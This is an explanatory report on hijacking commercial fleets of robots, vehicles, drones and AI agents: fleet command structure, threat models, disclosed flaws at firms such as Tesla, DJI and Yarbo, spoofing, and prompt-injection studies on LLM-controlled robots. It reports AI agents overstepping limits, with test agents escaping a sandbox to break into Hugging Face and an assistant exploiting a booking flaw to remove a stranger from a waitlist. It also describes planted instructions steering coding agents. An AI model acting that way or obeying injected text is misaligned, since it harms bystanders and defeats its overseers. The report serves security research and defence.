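# Hijacked fleets of commercial robots, vehicles, drones and trading agents: threat models, incidents and kill switches

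## How commercial fleets are commanded, and what it means to hijack one

A commercial fleet is a set of machines or software agents that one company, the operator, runs through shared software and a shared command service. Fleets can consist of robotaxis (taxis without a human driver), delivery robots, drones, household robots, or AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, either in a machine or through online accounts. Hijacking a fleet or an agent means making it act for an outsider's ends instead of its operator's. A small staff can direct thousands of cars through the central service, so an intruder who took control of that service could direct all of them, while someone who steals a car gets only one.

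### How large the fleets are

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, leads the American robotaxi business. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put its fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, added a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The most exact count comes from a June 2026 safety recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed a Bloomberg breakdown that shows the cars concentrated in a few places, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix.

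It is harder to tell how many vehicles Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, operates. The latest public count, from May 2025, is "over 1,000" driverless vehicles, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides*. Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave cities and distances but no number of cars. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported 30 cities and about 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving in the quarter.

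Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of Apollo Go's fleet size. In February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a fleet of 3,000 Waymo cars drove over four million miles a week. If each Apollo Go car drove as far, covering 34 million kilometres in a quarter would take about 1,200 of them. The real fleet is probably larger, because some cars may have stood idle. Apollo Go suspended paid rides across Wuhan after a mass stoppage there in late March, and in November it was still road-testing in part of the city before a phased return, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

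Smaller fleets are growing quickly too. The ride-hailing platform Ruqi, which serves Guangzhou and Shenzhen, had over 600 robotaxis in November 2026, twice as many as at the end of 2025, according to 周's *如祺出行自动驾驶商业化提速 Robotaxi运营规模翻倍* (2026). Not all of these vehicles are taxis. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 vehicles in one Beijing test zone cover eight uses, including delivery, street sweeping and security patrols.

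### One order, from the phone to the wheels

When a customer orders a robotaxi, the phone app sends the request to the fleet server, the central service that identifies the members of the fleet, receives their data and sends them orders. The server picks an available car nearby with enough charge and sends it a pick-up point and a destination. Software in the car works out a path from cameras, other sensors and a stored map, and turns that path into signals for the motor, brakes and steering. The server does not normally send steering commands. Throughout the trip, the car reports its location, speed and any failures to the server. When the trip ends, the server charges the customer and gives the car its next job. A delivery robot works in much the same way, with a locked compartment in place of the passenger seats.

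When the onboard software cannot resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a human remote assistant. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The assistant looks at the car's camera views and supplies context, while the onboard software keeps driving and weighs the answer against its sensor data. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, according to Waymo, or one for every 43 cars, so they could not take over every car by hand if something went wrong with the whole fleet. They also mostly wait for a car to send a request, which Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) identified as a problem in emergencies, when a car or the people around it need someone to step in immediately.

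An intruder at a remote assistant's console could mislead a car if the console only sends advice, and could steer it if the console allows remote driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that neither Aurora's staff "nor external actors can remote control a vehicle when it is on the road". Tesla told Markey that its assistants can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven American operators by Markey's office. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Apollo Go and WeRide use true remote driving.

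The line between advice and control is less firm than the companies suggest. All seven told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, and Markey's office cited that finding against the companies' assurances. The safety researcher Philip Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, calling the assistants human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. We can't infer from one failure how often the software catches bad advice, and every company refused to disclose even how often its assistants step in.

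Several operators design their cars to enter a safe state when the link to the assistant drops or slows too much. A safe state is the condition a machine should reach when it cannot continue, which for a car usually means pulling over. Interiano described the same fallback for Aurora's trucks, which make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers a request.

### The same parts in a software agent

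The parts of an AI agent that works through online accounts correspond closely to those of a robot or vehicle. People build such an agent by giving a large language model a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). Most useful agents also hold credentials, which are keys, passwords or tokens that a system accepts as proof of the right to give orders or read data.

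When a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment, the model reads the request together with its standing instructions and chooses a tool, such as the calendar. The tool contacts the calendar service and presents the user's credential. The model reads the text the service returns and picks the next step, repeating this loop until the task is finished or the agent stops without finishing it. The model acts as the onboard driving software does in a vehicle, and the tools act as the motors. The harm an agent can do depends mostly on its credentials, so hijacking one that can move money is much more dangerous than hijacking one that can only read a calendar.

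A robotaxi receives its orders over a network link and sees the road through its cameras, whereas a language model receives both orders and observations as text. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page all end up in the same input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

### Where the authority sits

Five places in these systems carry the power to make a fleet act, or to change how it acts.

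| Place | In a robotaxi fleet | In a fleet of software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet server | Assigns trips, sets the service area, recalls cars | Assigns tasks, starts and stops agents |
| Update channel | Replaces the driving software | Replaces the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Operator console | Answers requests for help; at some companies, drives | Approves or overrides actions |
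| Credentials | Prove to cars and servers that an order is genuine | Open the user's or the company's accounts |
| Trusted inputs | Camera images, satellite position, maps | Web pages, emails, documents, tool results |

A central order can reach every car in a fleet at once. In 2026, after its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones, Waymo used this power to restrict freeway driving until it had a software fix, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Anyone who gained the same authority could lift such a restriction as easily as impose one. Household machines, such as the DJI Romo robot vacuums discussed in the next section, can depend on a central service in the same way.

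The update channel, which an operator uses to send new software to every member of a fleet, gives deeper access. Aurora's assurance about remote control and the other companies' promises that a car will reject bad advice depend on how the software is designed, so they hold only while the car runs the software that the company wrote. An attacker who could replace that software would not have to get past its safeguards.

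A console normally reaches one vehicle at a time, and in an advice-only design it matters mainly when a car has sent a request. Credentials matter in every design, because a server will generally accept anyone who presents a valid one. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote in its reply to Markey, published alongside Interiano's, that both ends of a connection to its vehicles must present a certificate and that its system has controls against expired commands. These measures make it harder for an outsider to impersonate the company, but they help much less if the outsider has taken over a computer that already holds a valid certificate.

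Trusted inputs are unusual because whoever controls them gives no orders. A false road sign or a doctored web page supplies false information, and the machine's own software acts on it. A sign affects only the cars that pass it, but thousands of agents may read the same page.

### A threat model in four parts

A threat model describes what an operator is defending against. For fleets, it needs to cover who the attacker is, what access they start with, what they want, and what the fleet can do physically or financially. Leaving out any of these tends to produce either panic or complacency. For example, "Hackers could take over robotaxis" leaves out how the attackers would reach the fleet and why they would want to.

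A criminal group, a former employee with a grudge, a foreign intelligence service or a researcher who means no harm might attack a fleet of a thousand robotaxis in one city. Attackers may soon include software as well. OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton, quoted in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, expects attackers to deploy groups of offensive AI agents deliberately. A current employee who turns against the company is not really an outsider but belongs in the threat model, since the defences have to cope with both insiders and outsiders.

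An attacker might start with only a customer account, or with greater access, such as a staff password, a position at a software supplier, or a few hours alone with one car. The argument about overseas assistants concerns staff access. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad, and Markey's office argues that this adds cybersecurity risk because foreign laws and standards may apply to them. The argument is reasonable, but a password stolen in Ohio would be just as useful to an attacker, and the office cited no intrusion through an overseas centre.

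The fleet can drive, stop, block a street, carry passengers somewhere they did not ask to go, film its surroundings and charge customers' cards. Its batteries limit its range. The cars should keep avoiding collisions while the original driving software stays in place, so an attacker who can only assign destinations can do less harm than one would expect from the number of cars.

Which of these abilities matter depends on the attacker's aim, which might be ransom, disruption, spying, injury or attention. An extortionist only needs to stop the cars and keep them stopped, and control of the fleet server would probably be enough for that. A spy wants the camera footage and would prefer that the cars run normally so that nobody investigates. Someone who wants to hurt people also has to defeat the onboard software, which in most designs means reaching the update channel, presumably the part that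 operators protect most strongly. So the most harmful aim generally requires the most access. Fleets whose consoles allow remote driving are a partial exception, though Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour would reduce the harm an attacker could do this way if the car itself enforces it.

### What does not count as a hijack

Unlike a hijack, an ordinary malfunction involves no attacker. Waymo's June recall, for example, followed more than a dozen incidents since early April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into work zones, according to Insurance Journal. A hijack might have looked the same to a driver behind one of those cars, which is one reason operators need records that can show afterwards whether an attacker was involved. The remedy also differs. An operator can fix a malfunction with an order from the fleet server and then a software update, but after a hijack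 the attacker may control the server and the update channel.

When a paying customer misuses a fleet, the operator stays in command. Someone who sends drugs by delivery robot or leaves a burglary by robotaxi is using the service as sold, and the company can deal with that by closing the account. A customer who discovers that their account can also control other people's machines, and uses it to do so, is hijacking them.

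Agents can also misbehave without an attacker directing them. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to have no internet access, but in July 2026 they found a way online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they had concluded that the solution to their test was there. Tuquero reported that Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and that OpenAI took even longer to realise its own agents were responsible.

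Axios described a much smaller case of the same pattern in a consumer product. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class, and the agent used a flaw it found in the booking system to remove a stranger from the list. The man had not asked for that, so it was hardly misuse, and no outsider had captured the agent. The distinction made no difference to the person who lost the place, but it matters to anyone designing a stop mechanism. A captured agent can return to work once its operator has shut the intruder out. With no intruder to remove, stopping and restarting this agent would have left it with the same model, tools and credentials.

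## Control of a fleet through its central service

Before a fleet server acts on an order, it has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may command that particular machine (authorisation). If it skipped the second check, anyone with a valid account could command any machine in the fleet, and better security on the machines themselves would not prevent it.

The server applies the same rules to every machine, so a mistake in authentication or authorisation exposes the whole fleet. The machines can't easily detect the mistake, because an order that the server has wrongly accepted looks the same as a genuine one. In most of the public cases, the mistake was in authorisation. The server correctly identified a customer or device, but then let it reach everybody else's machines.

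### Tesla's server and the Senate testimony

In March 2017, Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas and reported security flaws to the company, gained control of the server Tesla uses to exchange data and commands with its customers' cars. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, which made the episode public in 2020, a bug let Hughes impersonate any car in the fleet when communicating with the server. He could look up any Tesla and send it commands.

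Hughes's demonstration was much smaller. He told Electrek's reporter exactly where the reporter's own Model S was. Then, from his home in North Carolina, he moved one car in California while on the phone to Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security. He used Summon, a feature that rolled an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. It is a fair inference that he could have done the same to every car, since the server treated them all alike. He could not have sent them across town, because Tesla's cars could not yet drive themselves there.

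Tesla fixed the main bug within hours and the related ones within days, and paid Hughes $50,000, several times its official maximum reward. That July, before the public knew what Hughes had found, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of Tesla's biggest concerns, and imagined a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island.

Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026 that the driving controls sit in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". On whether anyone had been able to take control of Tesla's vehicles, he said "the answer is simply no". Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* called that untrue. It cited Hughes and a 2016 demonstration in which researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent gained control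 of a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. Tesla patched the flaw they used within 10 days.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Moravy's remark about the central layer describes how Tesla builds its cars now, and Hughes's demonstration does not contradict it. Hughes sent a command that Tesla had created for owners, and the car's own software did the driving, so he never reached the steering or brakes directly. But the answer "no" also covered the past and applied to anyone, and on that Electrek has the better case. The answer holds only if "control" means more than moving a car from across the country. Electrek grants that there is no evidence of a malicious takeover, which may be what Moravy meant.

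The protected layer also does not prevent all outside control of the car, because Tesla's remote assistants can drive it at low speed. Someone who could impersonate an assistant could do the same without reaching that layer.

### Restaurant robots and vacuum cleaners

Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, makes robots that carry food in restaurants, clean floors and deliver items inside buildings. It had over 100,000 of them in more than 1,000 cities, according to Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*. In August 2025 a researcher who goes by BobDaHacker disclosed that the company's management platform asked users to log in but did not check which robots they were allowed to control. This let users view the deployed robots, change their settings, and create, cancel or redirect their tasks, according to *From Perception to Action* by VicOne, a firm that sells robot security.

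A person with that access chooses where a robot goes, and the robot finds its own way there. Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker’s home* (2025) uses food delivery to the attacker as its headline example. The worse outcomes described in the press, such as a shutdown of every robot in a restaurant chain, were predictions of what an attacker could do. According to Briefly, an intruder could also rename the robots, which would slow recovery by making it harder for staff to work out which machine was where.

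Pudu eventually fixed the flaw, but BobDaHacker (2025) wrote in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that the company ignored her emails until she contacted its biggest customers.

The DJI case of February 2026 began when Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wrote an app to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. When the app contacted DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that they were in 24 countries. The token that proved Azdoufal owned one vacuum also gave him access to all the others.

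Azdoufal could drive the vacuums, watch and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see floor plans of the homes they cleaned. He said he tried out the controls and live feeds with a friend. For the thousands of other machines, the evidence is that they were visibly reporting to his app, including a journalist's review unit. DJI conceded "a backend permission validation issue", as quoted by The Verge, but stressed that it had encrypted the connection throughout. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that encryption protects data travelling between the vacuum and the server, but doesn't protect it from someone the server has already let in.

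DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it through the company's reward programme, according to DroneDJ (2026). Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* dates the automatic updates to 8 and 10 February. In between, a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the flaw, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. The first patch had not reached all of them. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that a second flaw, which The Verge considered too serious to describe, remained unfixed. DJI promised to fix it within weeks.

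SharkNinja's vacuums had a similar weakness on a larger scale. Each vacuum held a digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud service, and anyone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to command others. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reported in mid-July that the flaw was still open, four months after a researcher known as tokay0 told the company. SharkNinja closed it three days later, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). The company made the change on its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install.

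The researcher tested control on two vacuums he had bought himself. He also watched one Amazon cloud region for a day and counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, of which about 674,000 sent a reply linked to the command feature. These are counts of machines he might have been able to control, but he did not take any of them over. The certificate worked only within its own region, which accidentally compartmentalised the fleet (divided it into groups so that one breach reaches only one group), but this gave little protection because a single group held over a million machines.

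### Mowers

Yarbo sells a yard robot on tank treads that takes a mower, a snowblower or other attachments. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed the journalist Hollister that he could take over these robots from Germany. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how he interrupted a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick. Makris was tracking more than 11,000 robots worldwide. He could also read owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations, and Hollister confirmed the data by visiting two owners' homes in California.

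To test the danger to a person, Hollister then lay on the ground, with the owner's permission, while Makris drove the 200-pound robot onto him from nearly 6,000 miles away. They kept the blades still and ran the robot in reverse so that the treads would reach him first. The robot pinned him until Makris moved it off, and no safety system intervened.

Two of Makris's more alarming claims went beyond that test. He said that a remote command could release the emergency stop after someone had pressed the red button, and that an intruder could reprogram a robot to spin up its blades. Both are plausible given the access he had, but Hollister doesn't describe a test of either. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) repeats the claim about the emergency stop as fact. If Makris is right about the button, it protects a bystander from a malfunction but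 not from someone who is still sending commands.

The flaws came from decisions that had made the robots easier to maintain. Every robot had the same administrator password, and a backdoor gave the company's engineers remote access. Owners could not turn the backdoor off, and it remained after a factory reset or ordinary updates, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7413 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Researchers generally give a company time to fix flaws before publishing them, but Makris did not wait because Yarbo's customer support had told him that remote access was a safe and useful feature.

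A day later the company's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann admitted that the core findings were accurate. By then Yarbo had disabled the remote-access tunnels and reset the passwords (Yarbo, 2026). The company initially planned to restore remote access under tighter controls, but Kohlmann later promised to remove the remote-access feature and let owners choose whether to install it (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). Yarbo then reported that it had retired the credentials shared across the fleet. In a second phase, it gave each robot its own credentials and limited users and devices to machines that they own or have permission to use. A password stolen from one robot should now give access only to that robot.

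Repairs like Yarbo's take longer to reach a fleet than SharkNinja's did, because part of the fault was in software on the robots. Some owners had sensibly taken their machines offline after the news, and Yarbo had to ask them to reconnect to receive the update.

Yarbo's competitor Mammotion had similar problems. In September 2026, *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reported 14 flaws in the company's online services. Some allowed an intruder to control a mower remotely, and an intruder could also have collected data on about 337,000 accounts.

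### A toy that repeats what an intruder tells it

In October 2026, Azdoufal showed that he could get into the service behind Eiliko, a talking companion robot from Energize Lab that runs on a large language model. The service exposed 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

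A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko robot and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. It called the reporter Martha, told her that her parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

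Azdoufal altered one robot, which belonged to a reporter who had agreed to the test. He said an attacker could change all 68,000 at once. That claim is unproven, though he saw nothing on the server that gave an obvious reason to doubt it. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

For a toy like this, control of speech matters more than control of the motors, because a child who trusts the toy may act on what it says. An intruder who has read the child's earlier conversations would know what to make it say.

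### Attacks on one machine at a time

Some remote attacks bypass the central service. In 2015 researchers reached a Jeep over the internet through its entertainment system and disabled it while Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, was driving it on a highway. The same weakness gave access to steering and brakes, so the researchers had deeper control of that car than Hughes had of any Tesla. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles that shared the flaw, but an intruder would have had to find and enter each one separately, whereas Hughes could reach every Tesla through a single server.

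The Chinese robot maker Unitree has had some security flaws that can be exploited remotely and others that require the attacker to be nearby. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported a remote flaw in one of its older models, which worked through an outside company's cloud service. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for that service and used it to change data and programs inside the machine, and that its newer models were unaffected. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the flaw intentional, but the existence of remote access does not by itself establish whether it was.

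In September 2025 Makris and his colleagues disclosed a way to take over newer Unitree robots from close range through Bluetooth, after the company had stopped replying to them. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported Unitree's statement of 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes. The headline refers to fleets because one captured robot could pass the attack to the next one within range.

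In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another attack that can be launched from near Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. It gave full control of the computer that governs the robot's movement. Laflamme used two robots in one room to test whether the attack could spread, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), so how it would behave across a warehouse full of them is a guess. The attack also depended on a flaw in the central service, which would release a robot's secret key to any Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check in July. Robot software it released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

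A nearby attacker often gets more direct control over a robot's motion than someone who enters through a server. IOActive (2026), a security firm that examined three consumer robots, found that a stranger up to 70 metres away could operate the motors of a powered exoskeleton while someone might be wearing it. The firm could also switch off a window-cleaning robot's suction while the robot was working. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, had flaws that let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026 that Spain's cybersecurity agency listed no fix.

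The server is usually the better target for an attacker who wants to disrupt a city, even though it offers more limited control. Getting within 70 metres of each of a thousand robots would take a long time and probably attract attention.

### Who found the flaws, and how much skill it took

Researchers found nearly all of these flaws, and Azdoufal found one by accident. None of the central-service cases involved a criminal who took over a fleet and used it. This is only limited reassurance, because researchers publish what they find, while thieves and spies have reason to keep quiet. According to TechSpot, DJI told customers that very few people had exploited its flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers, which leaves some unaccounted for. A company can make such a statement only if its records distinguish an owner's commands from a stranger's, and Yarbo was still adding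 proper logs of remote access after Makris had published.

Intruders usually gained more access to information than control over the machines' movement. The largest exposures at DJI, Shark and Energize Lab were cameras, maps, passwords and conversations. Hughes could move a car a few dozen feet, and the Pudu flaw gave control of the robots' errands. Yarbo is the main exception, because Makris could steer its heavy machines directly. An intruder can issue whatever orders the server normally sends, which are mostly destinations and simple commands unless the service also allows remote driving.

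None of these cases involved a robotaxi operator's server. Robotaxi operators have more money for security than a toy maker, and more to lose, but Tesla was already a large company in 2017 and its server still had a basic flaw in how it checked identity.

Robot makers as a group do not repair flaws reliably. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries describe attacks that work over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group could confirm fixes for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have unrecorded fixes. The group estimated that 81 could have serious physical effects, which does not mean anyone has carried out such attacks.

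AI tools are making flaws like these easier to find. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to help work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* and Lichtenberg both concluded that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit weaknesses.

The DJI case only partly supports that conclusion. Azdoufal is a software engineer, and DJI's own staff and two other researchers found the same flaw. The final step also took no skill, since the server gave him more than he had requested. The assistant shortened the tedious earlier work of learning how an undocumented product communicates with its maker's servers. Few owners would have spent weeks on that to drive a vacuum cleaner with a game controller.

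*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that researchers at the security firm Darknavy took control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour. Because skilled teams were already fast, AI is likely to matter more by enabling more people to try and by doing some of the searching itself. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that in a test Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs when given the code without hints. That result applies better to operators checking their own systems, because outsiders normally cannot read a fleet server's code. An outsider can still buy one robot and study how it communicates, which was all that Azdoufal and tokay0 needed to start.

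## False orders, false signals and injected instructions

An outsider can misdirect a fleet by feeding it false information, such as a taxi order with no passenger behind it, a counterfeit navigation signal or an instruction hidden in an email. This doesn't require taking over the server, and it can work even when the server and the machines all function as designed. Trading programs that react to false news have the same weakness. Repairs like DJI's and Yarbo's stop strangers from commanding other people's machines, but they would not prevent these attacks, because the false information arrives through channels the machines are supposed to use.

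### The Moscow taxi jam

On the morning of 1 September 2022, a burst of fake orders sent drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, to the Fili district of western Moscow, and their cars blocked part of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, one of the city's main roads. Holroyd's *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* reported hundreds of drivers. Yandex's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), put the number at "several dozen". Videos showed dozens of taxis, which fits the company's figure but doesn't rule out a larger one.

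The accounts also differ on how long the disruption lasted. Yandex said the attack lasted less than an hour, according to DIGIT, and that it would settle compensation for drivers stuck for at least 40 minutes. According to Holroyd, Forbes reported that the jam lasted more than two hours. Both may be right, because cancelling the orders would not have cleared the street at once. The hacktivist group Anonymous claimed the attack, and one account linked to it said that the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer organisation, had taken part. Yandex did not confirm who was responsible, according to The National Law Review.

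It isn't clear how the attackers placed the orders. Newsweek described a break-in through a technical flaw that Yandex had since fixed, but the company's phrase "bulk orders" could also describe orders from a crowd of fake customers. Either way, each order looked ordinary to the driver who received it. The system lacked a check that looked at the orders together and judged whether so many people were likely to want a taxi in the same place at once. Such a check is hard to design because the end of a concert produces much the same pattern. Yandex said afterwards that it had reworked its routing algorithm and improved its detection of such attacks.

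These cars all had human drivers, who still went to Fili because each saw only their own order. Nothing looked wrong until they arrived and found the street full of other taxis. A driverless car would also have no warning on the way, and it would have fewer options on arrival. A driver can phone the company, give up on the fare or follow a police officer's directions, and has a reason to complain quickly because waiting costs money. A stuck robotaxi may need a remote assistant. If several dozen needed help at once, they could occupy a large part of Waymo's 70 or so on-duty assistants.

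Once a robotaxi operator notices the pattern, it can cancel every trip and send the cars elsewhere without persuading anyone, but this works only for cars that still have room to move. The Drive compared the Moscow jam with an episode earlier in 2022, when driverless taxis from the American company Cruise blocked traffic in San Francisco for hours.

### False positions and false pilots

Drones and cars usually determine their position partly from satellite signals, and an ordinary civil receiver generally can't tell a genuine signal from a good imitation. An attacker can therefore shift a machine's apparent position by transmitting false signals nearby, without touching its software. Security researchers call this spoofing. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) groups forged GPS signals with altered road signs and false laser-sensor readings, all of which can give a vehicle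 a coherent but incorrect picture of its surroundings. Spoofing can also mislead a human driver, since the navigation screen will give directions from the wrong place.

The missing check here is comparing the satellite position with other evidence of location. A robotaxi has plenty of such evidence, because if the satellite position is false, what its cameras see should not match its stored map. A small drone over open fields or water probably has much less.

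The comparison also has to be fast. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that generative AI can produce false sensor readings that get past standard detectors because they are physically consistent. One check in their survey looks for the faint trace that the electricity grid leaves in audio and video recordings, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That is too slow for a protective relay on a power grid, which works in 4-millisecond cycles, and would be too slow for a drone deciding whether to turn. An operator could still use slow checks before take-off or to verify a spoken command.

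Attackers can also take over a drone that doesn't verify who is flying it. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that could find Parrot AR.Drones within Wi-Fi range, disconnect their owners and take over their controls and cameras. The Parrot drone accepted only one pilot at a time, but it never checked that the pilot was its owner. It could have done so by requiring a credential stored in the owner's app before accepting commands. Kamkar presented SkyJack as a way to build an army of captured drones, though it had to get close to each one. The AR.Drone was also a consumer product flown from a phone or tablet, so the case is weak evidence about the radio links of today's commercial drones.

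UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reported that text placed in a machine's surroundings can hijack its decisions without anyone hacking its software. Drones, self-driving cars and other robots that use cameras may all be vulnerable. An attacker using a printed sign needs no radio equipment, but the attack can work only if the machine relies on a model that reads text and may act on it.

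### Instructions planted where a machine will find them

The Santa Cruz researchers were studying a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text, speech or images where an AI agent will encounter them, so that it treats them as instructions. A language model can't reliably tell from its input who gave an instruction or whether that person had any right to give it.

Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that planted spoken phrases of one to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one) could halt a robot or disrupt its work if they sounded like plausible safety warnings. The model was behaving as intended, because its developers wanted it to take warnings seriously. They can't simply train it to ignore strangers, since a bystander who shouts a warning may be right.

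Researchers at the security firm Darknavy used spoken commands to hijack a commercially available humanoid robot in a controlled test, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The hijacked robot then passed the attack by short-range wireless to a second robot that was not connected to the network.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm. Coding agents are programs built on a language model that write and run their own code and can use files and the web. The researchers wrote 36 tasks, set in places such as an office and a laboratory, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on them. Some tasks were harmful requests from the user, and others were innocent requests that the surroundings made dangerous. In the rest, a third party had planted instructions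 in something the agent had to read, such as an email, an update from the robot's maker or the output of the robot's driver software.

The planted instructions succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it was set to do. No model refused any task or asked for confirmation before acting. These rates represent nine or ten successes out of 11, so the best and worst results differ by one case and can't be used to rank the models. The researchers also wrote the cases by hand, so the rates depend partly on how difficult they made them.

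More reasoning did not help Astra notice injected instructions. Its rate of harmful outcomes on injected instructions was 91% at both low and high reasoning effort, while its rate across all 36 tasks rose from 72% to 94%. The extra reasoning seems to have made it better at finishing whatever it had started.

One of the injection cases used an email with a false figure for how far a joint of the arm could turn. An agent that accepted the figure would change the robot's configuration and cut the joint's range from 320 degrees to 40, and every later task would run under the new limit. Another case tried to make the agent approve the installation of malicious software by pressing a key with the arm. Agent frameworks normally require a person to confirm such a step, but that safeguard covers the agent's actions in software, not keys it presses with the arm.

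Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real arm with Astra, once each. The agent caused all five harmful outcomes, including wiping a bare memory module with a wet tissue. None of the five tasks involved injection, so the injection results come only from simulation. This hardly matters for the joint-limit case, because the harm is a changed file, which an agent can produce whether or not the arm is real.

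### Agents in vehicles

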